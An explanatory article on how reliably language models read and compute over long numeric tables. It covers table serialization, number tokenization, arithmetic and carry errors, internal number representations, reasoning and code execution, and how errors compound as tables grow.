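# How Reliably Language Models Analyze Long Numeric Tables as Scientific Assistants

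## What does a language model have to do to read a table of numbers?

A language model is a computer program that continues the text it receives by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Scientists now use language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini as research assistants. A scientist pastes in the results of an experiment, or gives the model access to the file, and asks what the results show.

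Most such results are tables of numbers. In machine learning research they include training logs, the scores of competing models on a set of tests, and activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. A person sees a table as a grid and can run a finger down a column. Unless a language model is given an image of the table, it gets one long string of text and has to recover the rows and columns from that.

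### A small training log

Suppose a researcher trains four versions of a neural network, A to D, twice each. The log has one row per training run. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training. The step counts the updates the network had gone through when the software wrote the row. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Accuracy is the share of test questions the network got right.

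| run | seed | step | loss | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2000 | 0.412 | 0.871 |
| A | 2 | 2000 | 0.421 | 0.868 |
| B | 1 | 2000 | 0.398 | 0.886 |
| B | 2 | 2000 | 0.447 | 0.849 |
| C | 1 | 4000 | 0.405 | 0.874 |
| C | 2 | 4000 | 0.409 | 0.872 |
| D | 1 | 4000 | 0.436 | 0.857 |
| D | 2 | 4000 | 0.402 | 0.881 |

Before a model can take this in, some piece of software has to write it out as text, a step called serialization. In CSV, a common format that puts commas between values, the log becomes:

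```
run,seed,step,loss,accuracy
A,1,2000,0.412,0.871
A,2,2000,0.421,0.868
B,1,2000,0.398,0.886
B,2,2000,0.447,0.849
C,1,4000,0.405,0.874
C,2,4000,0.409,0.872
D,1,4000,0.436,0.857
D,2,4000,0.402,0.881
```

Stacked columns help people read a table, but to the model a line break is just another character. The value 0.849 is far from the word "accuracy" in the text. It is an accuracy because it comes fifth in its line, just as "accuracy" comes fifth in the first line.

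Software could also write the same log column by column: the word "accuracy" followed by all eight accuracies, then the next column. Each value is then close to its label, but the parts of a row are far apart, and the model has to count positions to match a loss with its run. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three small models identical made-up tables in both orders and asked for single values, with no working allowed. The models did better with row order on tall tables and with column order on wide ones. Wrong answers tended to come from the right row but the wrong column in row order, and from the right column but the wrong row in column order. Asked for the loss of run B with seed 2 in the log above, a model might give 0.849 (the accuracy from the same row) if the log is in row order, or 0.398 (the loss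 from the row above) if it is in column order.

Other formats use more punctuation. Markdown separates columns with vertical bars, and HTML wraps every cell in tags. For a set of telecommunications tables, *TeleTables* (2026) measured 42% fewer tokens in Markdown than in HTML. The best format depends on the model and the dataset. In *TeleTables*, most models did best with HTML, but the Llama models did better with Markdown. *LTEM* (2026) compared six formats and found that their ranking changed from one dataset to the next.

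### Tokens, the context window and attention

A token is the unit of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, it can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. Numbers use up tokens faster. Some model families give every digit its own token and others group up to three digits, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) explain in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. If each comma, decimal point and line break also takes one token, the first row of the log comes to 15 tokens under three-digit grouping and 21 under single digits. English prose of the same length would need about five. (How the splitting affects arithmetic is a subject of its own.)

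The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and says it must also hold the model's reply. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens for each of its latest models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. At 15 to 21 tokens a row, a million tokens would hold about 48,000 to 67,000 rows of the example log. Most logs therefore fit, but the model may still read them inaccurately, because accuracy tends to fall as the window fills.

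A model uses attention to connect a question with the cell that answers it. For each token it processes, the model computes a score for every token up to that point and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax, the usual conversion, gives token *i* the weight exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), where *s*ᵢ is its score and the sum runs over all the scored tokens. The model then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, and repeats this in successive layers. Because the weights have a fixed total, any weight given to a number added to the table leaves less for the others.

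*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 openly available models and found a common sequence in how they process tables. The early layers spread attention over the whole table, the middle layers concentrate it on the cells relevant to the question, and the late layers strengthen those cells' contribution to the answer. When one Llama model was asked which nation won the most gold medals, attention in its middle layers gathered on the cell "China" and the header "Gold". Blocking attention to the table in the early layers made answers much worse, so they seem to depend on the broad scan. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may differ in detail.

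Models also appear to recover some of the table's row and column structure. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Haiku model, reports internal features that respond to the row number or the column number at the separators of a Markdown table. Reading the CSV version of the log requires roughly this kind of position-counting.

### Why numbers are less forgiving than prose

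A reader can still get the gist of a newspaper article with a few words crossed out, because the rest of the text repeats and implies what is missing. A column of accuracies has almost no such redundancy. If run B's score of 0.849 with seed 2 were missing, a reader could not recover it from the other seven rows. *SepSeq* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names this as a main reason why long sequences of numbers are hard for language models, along with the fact that neighboring numbers look alike but have quite different roles in the calculation.

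A single misread number in the log can change which run ranks first. Run C has the highest mean accuracy, 0.873. If the model swaps the last two digits of B's 0.849 and reads 0.894, B's mean rises to 0.890 and B ranks first. If the model instead attends to the row below and reads C's second accuracy as 0.857 instead of 0.872, C falls to last place and A ranks first. Neither misreading looks odd, because 0.894 and 0.857 are both believable accuracies. A misread word in a sentence usually produces nonsense, which the reader can notice.

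### Four operations

Questions about a table differ in how many cells they depend on and in what has to happen once the model has found them.

| Operation | Question about the log | Values needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What was the loss of run B with seed 2? | 1 | 0.447 |
| Comparison | With seed 1, was A or D more accurate? | 2 | A, by 0.871 to 0.857 |
| Aggregation | What is the mean accuracy over all rows? | 8 | about 0.870 |
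| Inferring a relation | How does accuracy vary with loss? | 16 | the lower the loss, the higher the accuracy |

Lookup means finding and repeating the value in one cell. Comparison means looking up two values and judging which is larger. Aggregation means computing one answer, such as a count, sum, maximum or mean, from many cells, often after filtering them. To count the rows with an accuracy above 0.870, for example, a model has to check all eight rows and arrive at five.

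Researchers divide these tasks slightly differently. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) progresses from exact lookup to filtering to aggregation over the filtered rows, while Su, Pi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving from Lessons*, treat finding an extreme value and multi-step arithmetic as separate classes. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) usefully distinguishes locating the data from calculating with it. If a model picks the right rows but gives the wrong mean, the problem is in the computation, and a better table format will probably not fix it.

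Inferring a relation is harder still because the question doesn't specify which rows or formula to use. In the log, lower loss goes with higher accuracy in all 28 pairs of rows, but the rows are not sorted by loss, so a reader can't see this pattern just by reading down the page.

A relation may also be too weak to report. The rows at step 4000 have a mean accuracy 0.0025 higher than those at step 2000, but the two seeds of run B alone differ by 0.037. A good analyst would conclude that the log gives no real evidence that longer training helped. To reach that conclusion, a model has to do more than calculate the difference. It also has to compare the difference with the scatter in the data.

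The order of difficulty holds for tables of similar size. A lookup among 50,000 rows can easily be harder than a mean over eight.

### Three ways of working

The correct answer to "which run has the highest mean accuracy?" is C, but a model could mistakenly answer B because B has the highest single accuracy, 0.886.

A model can give a **direct answer**, with no intermediate working and no tools. It must then sort the rows by run, compute four means and compare them before it writes its first word. *TableVista* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables, describes this as doing a multi-step computation in a single forward pass (one trip of the input through the model's layers). A model that goes by the largest value in the column will answer B, and the user can't tell from the one-letter reply what went wrong.

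Reasoning models generate intermediate steps that the user may never see, so a short reply does not prove that a model answered directly. OpenAI counts and bills these steps as output even though they do not appear in the answer. Anthropic lists thinking as "always on" for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

**Reasoning in text** means that the model writes out its working before it answers, without running any code:

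```
A: (0.871 + 0.868) / 2 = 0.8695
B: (0.886 + 0.849) / 2 = 0.8675
C: (0.874 + 0.872) / 2 = 0.8730
D: (0.857 + 0.881) / 2 = 0.8690
```

Each line is now in the context window, so the last step needs only four numbers. The model still has to copy eight values correctly, leave none out and do the arithmetic itself, one token at a time. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) gives an example of how this can fail. A model called Table-R1, working without code, answered an averaging question with 918.67 when the correct mean was 922, although the table it was given contained every value it needed. A reader who has the working can check it line by line, which takes about a minute for eight rows but is impractical for 8,000.

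With **code execution**, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model reads the output. In Python, with the log loaded from its file as `df`, one line is enough:

```
df.groupby("run")["accuracy"].mean().idxmax()
```

The computer returns C, and it would do so just as dependably for 80,000 rows. The model needs the column names and a correct understanding of the question, but it doesn't need to read any of the accuracies. *ASTRA* (2026) calls this symbolic reasoning and groups the other two ways together as textual reasoning. That grouping hides an important difference, because a model that answers directly has nowhere to put an intermediate result.

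Using code introduces other risks. If the question asks for the mean but the program looks for the maximum, it will return B without an error message. Even a correct program would return A if a crashed training had left an accuracy of 0.000 in one of run C's rows. These are silent errors, meaning wrong results from an analysis that ran without any warning or failure. *SciTaRC* (2026), which tests models on tables from scientific papers, also found that programs were brittle when the table's layout was irregular. And if the data exist only as text in the prompt, the model may have to retype them into its program. Sun and colleagues warn that it can drop or alter numbers as it does so, and a correct calculation then runs on the wrong data.

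### What a score has to come with

Researchers usually measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the percentage that a model gets right. That percentage depends heavily on the mix of questions. On a test with 80 lookups and 20 aggregations, a model that gets every lookup right and every aggregation wrong scores 80%, which would badly mislead a scientist who wants means and counts. Su and colleagues make this criticism of overall accuracy, so they sort their questions by operation.

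How the model works through the table matters at least as much. A score of "90% on tables" could describe direct answers about eight rows or programs run over 80,000 rows, and a reader couldn't infer one result from the other. *MATA* (2026) compared written reasoning with two kinds of code and found that no method was consistently best across model families and sizes.

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* traces these differences to the wording of the prompt, to the scaffold (the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it its tools) and most of all, particularly for openly available models, to the company that hosts the model. Some hosting services cut replies short, and the evaluator may count those replies as wrong answers. Developers also replace their models within months, and a weakness measured in one model may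 be gone in its successor. A score is therefore of little use to someone deciding whether to give a model a log to analyze unless it is reported with the model's name, the date of the test, how the model worked on the tables and how large they were.

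## How does splitting numbers into tokens affect arithmetic and comparison?

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model reads it. Developers settle on a tokenizer before they train the model, and users cannot change it afterwards. For numbers, tokenizers differ in how many digits they put in a token and in which end of the number they start from. The number 1234567 comes out like this:

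| Scheme | Tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, Gemini 2.5 |
| Three-digit groups from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Llama 3, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Three-digit groups from the right | 1 · , · 234 · , · 567 | Models in the row above, if the user types the commas |

GPT-3, from 2020, had no specific rule for splitting numbers. Its tokenizer gave frequent character sequences their own tokens, so 710 could be a single token while 711 was not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Two numbers of the same length could therefore split in different places, whereas the schemes in the table split all numbers of the same length in the same places.

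The evidence for Claude and Gemini is indirect. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google sent numbers of different lengths to the Claude and Gemini token counters. The count rose by one for every three digits with Claude Opus 4.1 and by one for every digit with Gemini 2.5. Newer Claude models may differ, because Anthropic has since changed its tokenizer. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the software developer Simon Willison found that the same input came to 5,039 tokens in Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,335 in Claude Opus 4.7.

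How a tokenizer groups digits matters most for long whole numbers in a log. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left gives the step counts 2000, 20000 and 200000 the same first token, 200, so the model has to work out that token's place value from the remaining digits. Losses and accuracies don't have this problem because grouping restarts after the decimal point, so 871 counts thousandths in both 0.871 and 0.8713.

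### Groups that do not line up

Singh and Strouse showed how much the direction of grouping could matter. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the versions of March 2023, to add whole numbers of seven to nine digits, after showing them eight solved examples. One of the sums splits as follows:

```
from the left:   830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36
from the right:  8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536
```

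When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups in the same place, adjusted for carries. For example, 080 and 456 make 536. When they are grouped from the left and the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, all its groups shift by a place and no longer line up with the groups being added. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) illustrates this with 1000, which splits into 100|0 from the left and 1|000 from the right. Only grouping from the right keeps the boundary in place when a carry makes a number longer.

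Adding commas to the numbers, which groups their digits from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. This grouping seems to have caused the gain. Singh and Strouse also tested whether it came from numbers with commas being more common in training data, or from the extra tokens giving the models more computation. Spaces, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in GPT-3.5, which counts against the first explanation. Separators that kept the grouping from the left brought no such gain, which counts against the second.

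The pattern of errors also supports this. When the answer was as long as one of the addends, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either grouping. When it was longer, as in the example, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Nearly all of those wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, so the error came at the start of the second token.

These results come from 2023 models, and GPT-4 was already less affected than GPT-3.5. Adding commas to the numbers in a log can also break a CSV file, where a comma starts a new column. Singh and Strouse found that it was safer to have GPT-3.5 rewrite the addition problem with commas before answering, and that it then did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start.

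### What the model has to write at once

Token size also determines how much of an answer a model must compute in a single pass. To write 578 as one token, the model must compute all three digits at once. If it writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens, it has a pass for each digit and gets feedback on each one during training.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that this matters more than how the model reads the question. They trained small networks from scratch on sums of three-digit numbers and varied the tokens in the question and in the answer separately. Networks that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, whichever way they read the question. Those that wrote it as one token often did not converge. (All of them saw and wrote numbers in reverse, units first, which makes digit-by-digit addition easier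 than it is for a commercial model.)

In their best runs, the two networks with mixed schemes reached almost the same accuracy, 98.9% with one-token answers and 98.6% with digit-by-digit answers. Only the network that used whole-number tokens for both input and output did clearly worse, at 85.3%. The experiment therefore supports the claim about how hard the task is to learn better than it supports a claim about final accuracy, which apparently depends on input tokenization as well.

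Two models that score differently on the same sums may have learned different tasks because they split numbers differently. Researchers rarely allow for this. Of 120 recent papers on numeric reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, about 10% reported how the models split numbers, and 69% compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

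Bie and colleagues tested newer models on much longer numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model to reply with only the sum, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. They graded leniently, accepting a reply if any number in it was correct.

Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better, though it still made errors when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Models such as GPT-5 can do hidden reasoning before they reply, so the test does not isolate answers given without reasoning.

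Two kinds of mistake account for most of the errors. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left begins its answer with 567900. The other is a close-carry error. In 11 + 19, the units add up to exactly 10, so a 1 carries to the tens, and a model that leaves it out writes 20. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes a number in the thirties.

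Close-carry errors and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

Misalignment errors reflect how the tokenizer groups digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was divisible by three, so that its tokenizer left no shorter group of one or two digits at the end. When models shifted a number, the shift was usually the width of one full token: most often three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and typically one place for Gemini and Gemma, which tokenize each digit separately.

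In the same data, however, the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, but that the odd group at the end cancels part of the benefit. A 60-digit number takes 60 single-digit tokens but only 20 three-digit tokens, which are presumably easier to keep in line. The comparison is between whole models, though, which differ in much besides their tokenizers.

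### How small carry errors add up

Close-carry errors have less to do with tokens, and Bie and colleagues describe them with a simple formula. Suppose a sum contains *n* close carries, and the model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others. If nothing else goes wrong, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that handles 98% of close carries correctly (*p* = 0.02) would get a sum with 15 of them (*n* = 15) right with probability 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74, so it would get about 26% of such sums wrong. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a sum with 15 of them would have numbers of about 75 digits.

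To test the formula, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, set *p* to match each model's overall error rate, and looked at where the first carry error occurred. The formula predicted the positions well for Gemma 3 27B, but several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

Adding up a column in a training log involves the same small steps as adding 75-digit numbers. A running total of 100 accuracies with three decimals takes 99 additions of at least three columns each, with roughly 60 close carries in all. At an illustrative *p* = 0.02, the total would be right only about 30% of the time, compared with about 92% for the eight rows of the example log. Bie and colleagues did not test running totals, so these figures only show how quickly a small error rate compounds when a model adds without a tool.

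### How a model stores the size of a number

A token starts out as an arbitrary label. Nothing about the token 871 indicates that it is larger than 868, so a model has to learn this from its training text. Researchers find out what the model has learned by training a probe, a small classifier or formula that estimates some property, such as the size of a number, from the model's activations.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B store numbers largely digit by digit. Its probe places each digit *t* on a circle, like an hour on a ten-hour clock, at the point (cos 2π*t*/10, sin 2π*t*/10). Using one circle per digit, the probe recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Reading the whole value from a single circle worked less than 1% of the time. The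 two models represent numbers similarly even though Llama 3 has one token for each number up to 999 and Mistral has one for each digit.

A code of this kind would explain some odd mistakes. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, Llama 3 8B is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. It also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, and got 94% right when that was the units digit and 92% when it was the hundreds digit. A model with a sense of overall size should have found the second kind much easier. For someone reading a log, this means that a model's misreadings need not be small ones: a false 0.649 in place of 0.849 may be as likely as a false 0.848. (Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, but they expect decimals to behave in the same way.)

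They also changed the code to test whether the model used it. Rotating a digit's circle halfway should add 5 to that digit without carrying, so that 375 becomes 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random replacement, and came close about half the time. The model clearly uses the circles, but it probably keeps the same information in other forms too.

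Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add whole numbers below 100. They describe the activation for a number *a* as a helix, a line that winds around as it rises:

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows steadily with the number. The others repeat with a period *T* of 2, 5, 10 or 100. The matrix *C* maps all the entries into the model's activation space. The entries with *T* = 10 represent the last digit, and those with *T* = 2 represent whether the number is even.

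Dials make addition easy because adding numbers means adding angles. For 47 + 36, the ten-step dial starts at 7 and turns six steps, passing zero and stopping at 3. The hundred-step dial turns from 47 to 83. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention copies both helices to the last token of the question, later layers combine them into the helix for 83, and the final layers turn this into the answer. When they replaced a number's real activation with the one their formula predicts, the replacement restored the correct answer about 86% as strongly as the real one did. The formula did less well for multiplication by 1.5, integer division and solving a simple equation, so a number's activation must contain more than the helix.

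Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models and two sizes of Llama 3, and concluded that all four use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, others respond to other features of the two numbers, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit. The model answers 158 because that number gets the highest total score. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the behavior, and 91% of the most important neurons matched a rule a person could recognize.

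The two accounts disagree about whether "algorithm" is the right word, but they may partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 8 would be a natural way to read the ten-step dial. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the periodic codes exist and see them as one part of a more complicated mechanism. On either account, the model combines many approximate signals to reach an answer. This usually works for small numbers but, unlike a column-by-column procedure, it doesn't guarantee an exact result.

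The tokenizer affects whether these codes develop. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports training on sums of six-digit numbers with two tokenizers. The model developed the dials for 2, 5 and 10 with three-digit tokens, but developed none of them when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. So splitting numbers also has a benefit, because the model sees the same parts repeatedly, which it would not with a million separate labels.

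### Decimals of different lengths and scientific notation

Language models are known to make the mistake of saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This may be because a tokenizer that groups up to three digits splits the numbers into 9 · . · 11 and 9 · . · 9, and 11 is larger than 9. Logs contain many such pairs because software often drops trailing zeros, writing 0.9 next to 0.871.

The explanation is incomplete, however, because models that read single digits make the same mistake. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) quotes Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning about 9.11 and 9.8. The model compared the whole parts correctly, then wrote, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." Qwen's tokenizer had split 11 into two single-digit tokens, but the model combined them and read them as a whole number. Writing out its reasoning did not correct the error in this case.

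Small changes in the wording can also reverse the answer. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model was always wrong in a question-and-answer layout beginning with "Q:" and always right in a plainer one. The tokenizer cannot account for the difference, since the two numbers split into the same tokens both times. Sandoval reports 1,000 trials per layout, but ran them at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so they are little more than one trial repeated. The model also compared 8.7 with 8.12 and 3.4 with 3.25 correctly in both layouts. The error is therefore real but inconsistent, and a user can't conclude much from seeing a model get one famous pair right.

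Scientific notation causes more trouble in small models. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models saw one solved example and had to answer directly.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct according to a probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1% | not tested |
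| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently copying the form of the example. Yet a probe could identify the larger number from the activations in well over 90% of cases, so the smaller models contained the information but failed to use it in their answers. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no errors.

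In text from scientific papers, the probes' best estimate of a number's size from Mistral's activations was typically off by 19%. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the estimates was no better than guessing, although a probe trained directly on the comparison did better. The accuracies in the example log run from 0.849 to 0.886, a difference of 4%. That is too small for a rough estimate of size to separate them, so a model has to get the digits right to rank them.

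Yuchi and colleagues tested only positive exponents. Learning rates and other small quantities in logs often have negative exponents, as in 3e-4 against 0.00025, where a larger number after the minus sign means a smaller value, so the scores may not carry over. A researcher can avoid the problem by writing each column in one notation with a fixed number of decimals before giving it to the model. For example, a model is much less likely to misorder 9.11 and 9.90 than 9.11 and 9.9.

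### What reasoning changes

Nearly all the weaknesses described so far are in models that answer immediately or reason very little. In late 2026, Willison compared Qwen3.8 27B with and without reasoning, using a test that another user had run on GPT-4o more than two years earlier. The models had to add two numbers of 1 to 13 digits and write the sum in words. GPT-4o and Qwen without reasoning were both given 30 sums for each of the 169 combinations of lengths. The percentages below are for pairs of equal length.

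| Digits in each number | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 100 | 73 | 97 | 23 | 13 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 90 | 93 | 53 | 47 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o added nine-digit numbers far more accurately than seven-digit ones. Its accuracy peaked at 6, 9 and 12 digits, the same period of three that Bie and colleagues found in GPT-5, but the effect was much stronger. Writing the answer in words probably adds to the effect, because English also names numbers in groups of three digits (thousands, millions), and at these lengths the tokens line up with the names. Qwen3.8's accuracy declined as numbers got longer, with no peak at 9 or 12 digits, as expected if it still splits numbers into single digits like earlier Qwen models.

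Over all combinations, Qwen got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right (23.57%) without reasoning and 167 of 169 with it. Reasoning took so much longer that Willison ran only one sum per combination. That is too few to measure accuracy at any particular length, but enough to show that overall accuracy was much higher with reasoning, since 167 out of 169 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 96% to 99.7%. One of the two failures was a two-digit number plus an eight-digit number, so the failures were not confined to the longest sums.

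The reasoning resembles column addition as taught in school. In one of the longer sums, the model wrote the two numbers under each other with spaces between the digits, and its output described adding from right to left and noted each carry. This removes the two main sources of error. Spacing out the digits keeps them aligned, and writing down each carry means the model no longer has to predict it while producing the leading digits.

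Models have also improved at multiplication. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), by the programmer S. Anand, tests models on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, asking each five times. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 10.

In May 2025, by Anand's count, no model had solved the last multiplication. That comparison is unreliable because the earlier script rounded the expected answer, so an exactly correct reply would not have matched it. Anand fixed the rounding but did not rerun the old models. Seven fixed problems are also a narrow test, and a product as memorable as the last one may well appear in training data. Still, a perfect score on all seven shows that the strongest models of mid-2026 could do arithmetic well beyond what a single log cell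 requires.

Reasoning comes at a price in time and tokens, which is easy to accept for one sum. A table may call for thousands.

### Proposed remedies

Several research groups want to represent numbers better so that models need less reasoning to handle them. Dutulescu and colleagues insert a special token before each number and compute its activation directly from the number's value, keeping the ordinary digits after it so that no information is lost. They trained GPT-2-type networks (a 2019 design) from scratch on arithmetic, comparison and conversion tasks with up to seven digits. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.7% to 72.4%, a consistent but modest gain. The method needs two passes for every training example, and they have not tried it on a large pretrained model.

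The experiment also tested NumeroLogic, an earlier method that puts a digit count before each number. It helped with one- and two-digit numbers but hurt with three- to seven-digit numbers, except for a negligible gain at four digits. Overall, it did worse than no remedy (63.3%).

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) proposes a more radical approach, BitTokens, which encodes each number as a single token and would also considerably reduce the number of tokens in a table. The paper evaluates this approach only on small language models and leaves open how a commercial system would reliably recognize numbers in its input, handle different notations and decide how many decimals to write.

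In *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, Chetverina (2026) proposes labeling every group of three digits with its magnitude, so 1234567 becomes 1m 234k 567. Decimals are padded with zeros and labeled too, so 0.19 becomes 190p and 0.9 becomes 900p, which makes it obvious that 0.9 is larger. The padding also makes 0.9 and 0.900 identical, which is a drawback for scientists because 0.900 reports a more precise measurement. Chetverina suggests an extra marker to preserve the difference. The scheme has not yet been tested in experiments.

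Other remedies change the training instead of the tokens. The usual training objective ignores how far a wrong token is from the correct value, so if the correct answer is 6, it treats 5 as no better than 1. Number Token Loss, which both Dutulescu and colleagues and Chetverina describe, adds a penalty that grows with the numerical distance. It works with any tokenizer, and its developers found that it improved arithmetic.

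Yuchi and colleagues tried something similar for their comparisons across notations. Most of the improvement came from ordinary further training on the task, which raised the average score of seven small models from 57.3% to 91.6%. Rewarding the models for storing the comparison clearly in their activations brought the average to 94.8%, although one of the seven got slightly worse.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact arithmetic circuits directly into the weights of two small models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. On whole numbers of one to six digits, each model answered 1,193 of 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications correctly. In most of the failures, the language model kept writing digits after the circuit had finished. In a test of whether the circuit would switch on by mistake, it stayed inactive on all 500 prompts with decimals, so in its present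 form it would not help with a column of decimal losses.

None of these works reports that its method is used in a widely deployed model, though companies do not publish everything about their designs. The only change to number encoding that clearly reached deployed models is the early move from GPT-3's irregular pieces to regular groups of one or three digits.

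## What goes wrong as a list or table of numbers gets longer?

A model adding up a column can make a mistake at any cell, so a model that handles single numbers well may still fail on a long table. This is mainly a problem when models read the table themselves instead of running code.

### One misread cell in a thousand

Misread cells compound in the same way as missed carries. If a model reads each cell correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of using all *n* values in a column correctly is *q*ⁿ. For a model that reads 99.9% of cells correctly, this chance shrinks quickly:

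| Cells in the column | 8 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that every value is right | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |

To have a 90% chance of getting all of 1,000 cells right, the model could misread no more than about one cell in 9,500.

The effect of a misread cell depends on the calculation. If a model reads one accuracy of 0.849 as 0.649 in a column of 1,000, the mean changes by only 0.0002, which is usually too little to matter. If it reads the same cell as 0.949, that cell may become the column's maximum, and the model would then rank the wrong run first. A count of accuracies above 0.870 changes only if the misreading moves a value across that threshold.

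Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that loses its place can misread a whole row. Suppose a table has 1,000 cells in 100 rows of ten, and each row is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If 99.9% of cells are right on average, the chance of a perfect table is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, compared with 37% if cell errors were independent. Errors can also become more frequent as the table grows, in which case *q*ⁿ overestimates the chance of a perfect table.

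A copying experiment suggests that the second effect can be large. Sun and colleagues gave two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B lists of numbers with three decimal places, such as −5.678, and asked for an exact copy. They used 50 lists for each range of lengths.

| Numbers in the list | 2–32 | 33–128 | 129–256 | 257–512 | 513–1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct version, perfect copies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% | 0% |
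| Thinking version, perfect copies | 100% | 72% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

The Instruct version copied the first 150 lists, roughly 14,500 numbers, without error. At an error rate low enough to fit that record, it would have copied more than 90% of the lists with 257 to 512 numbers correctly. But it copied only 7 of those 50 lists correctly, which corresponds to about one error in every 200 numbers.

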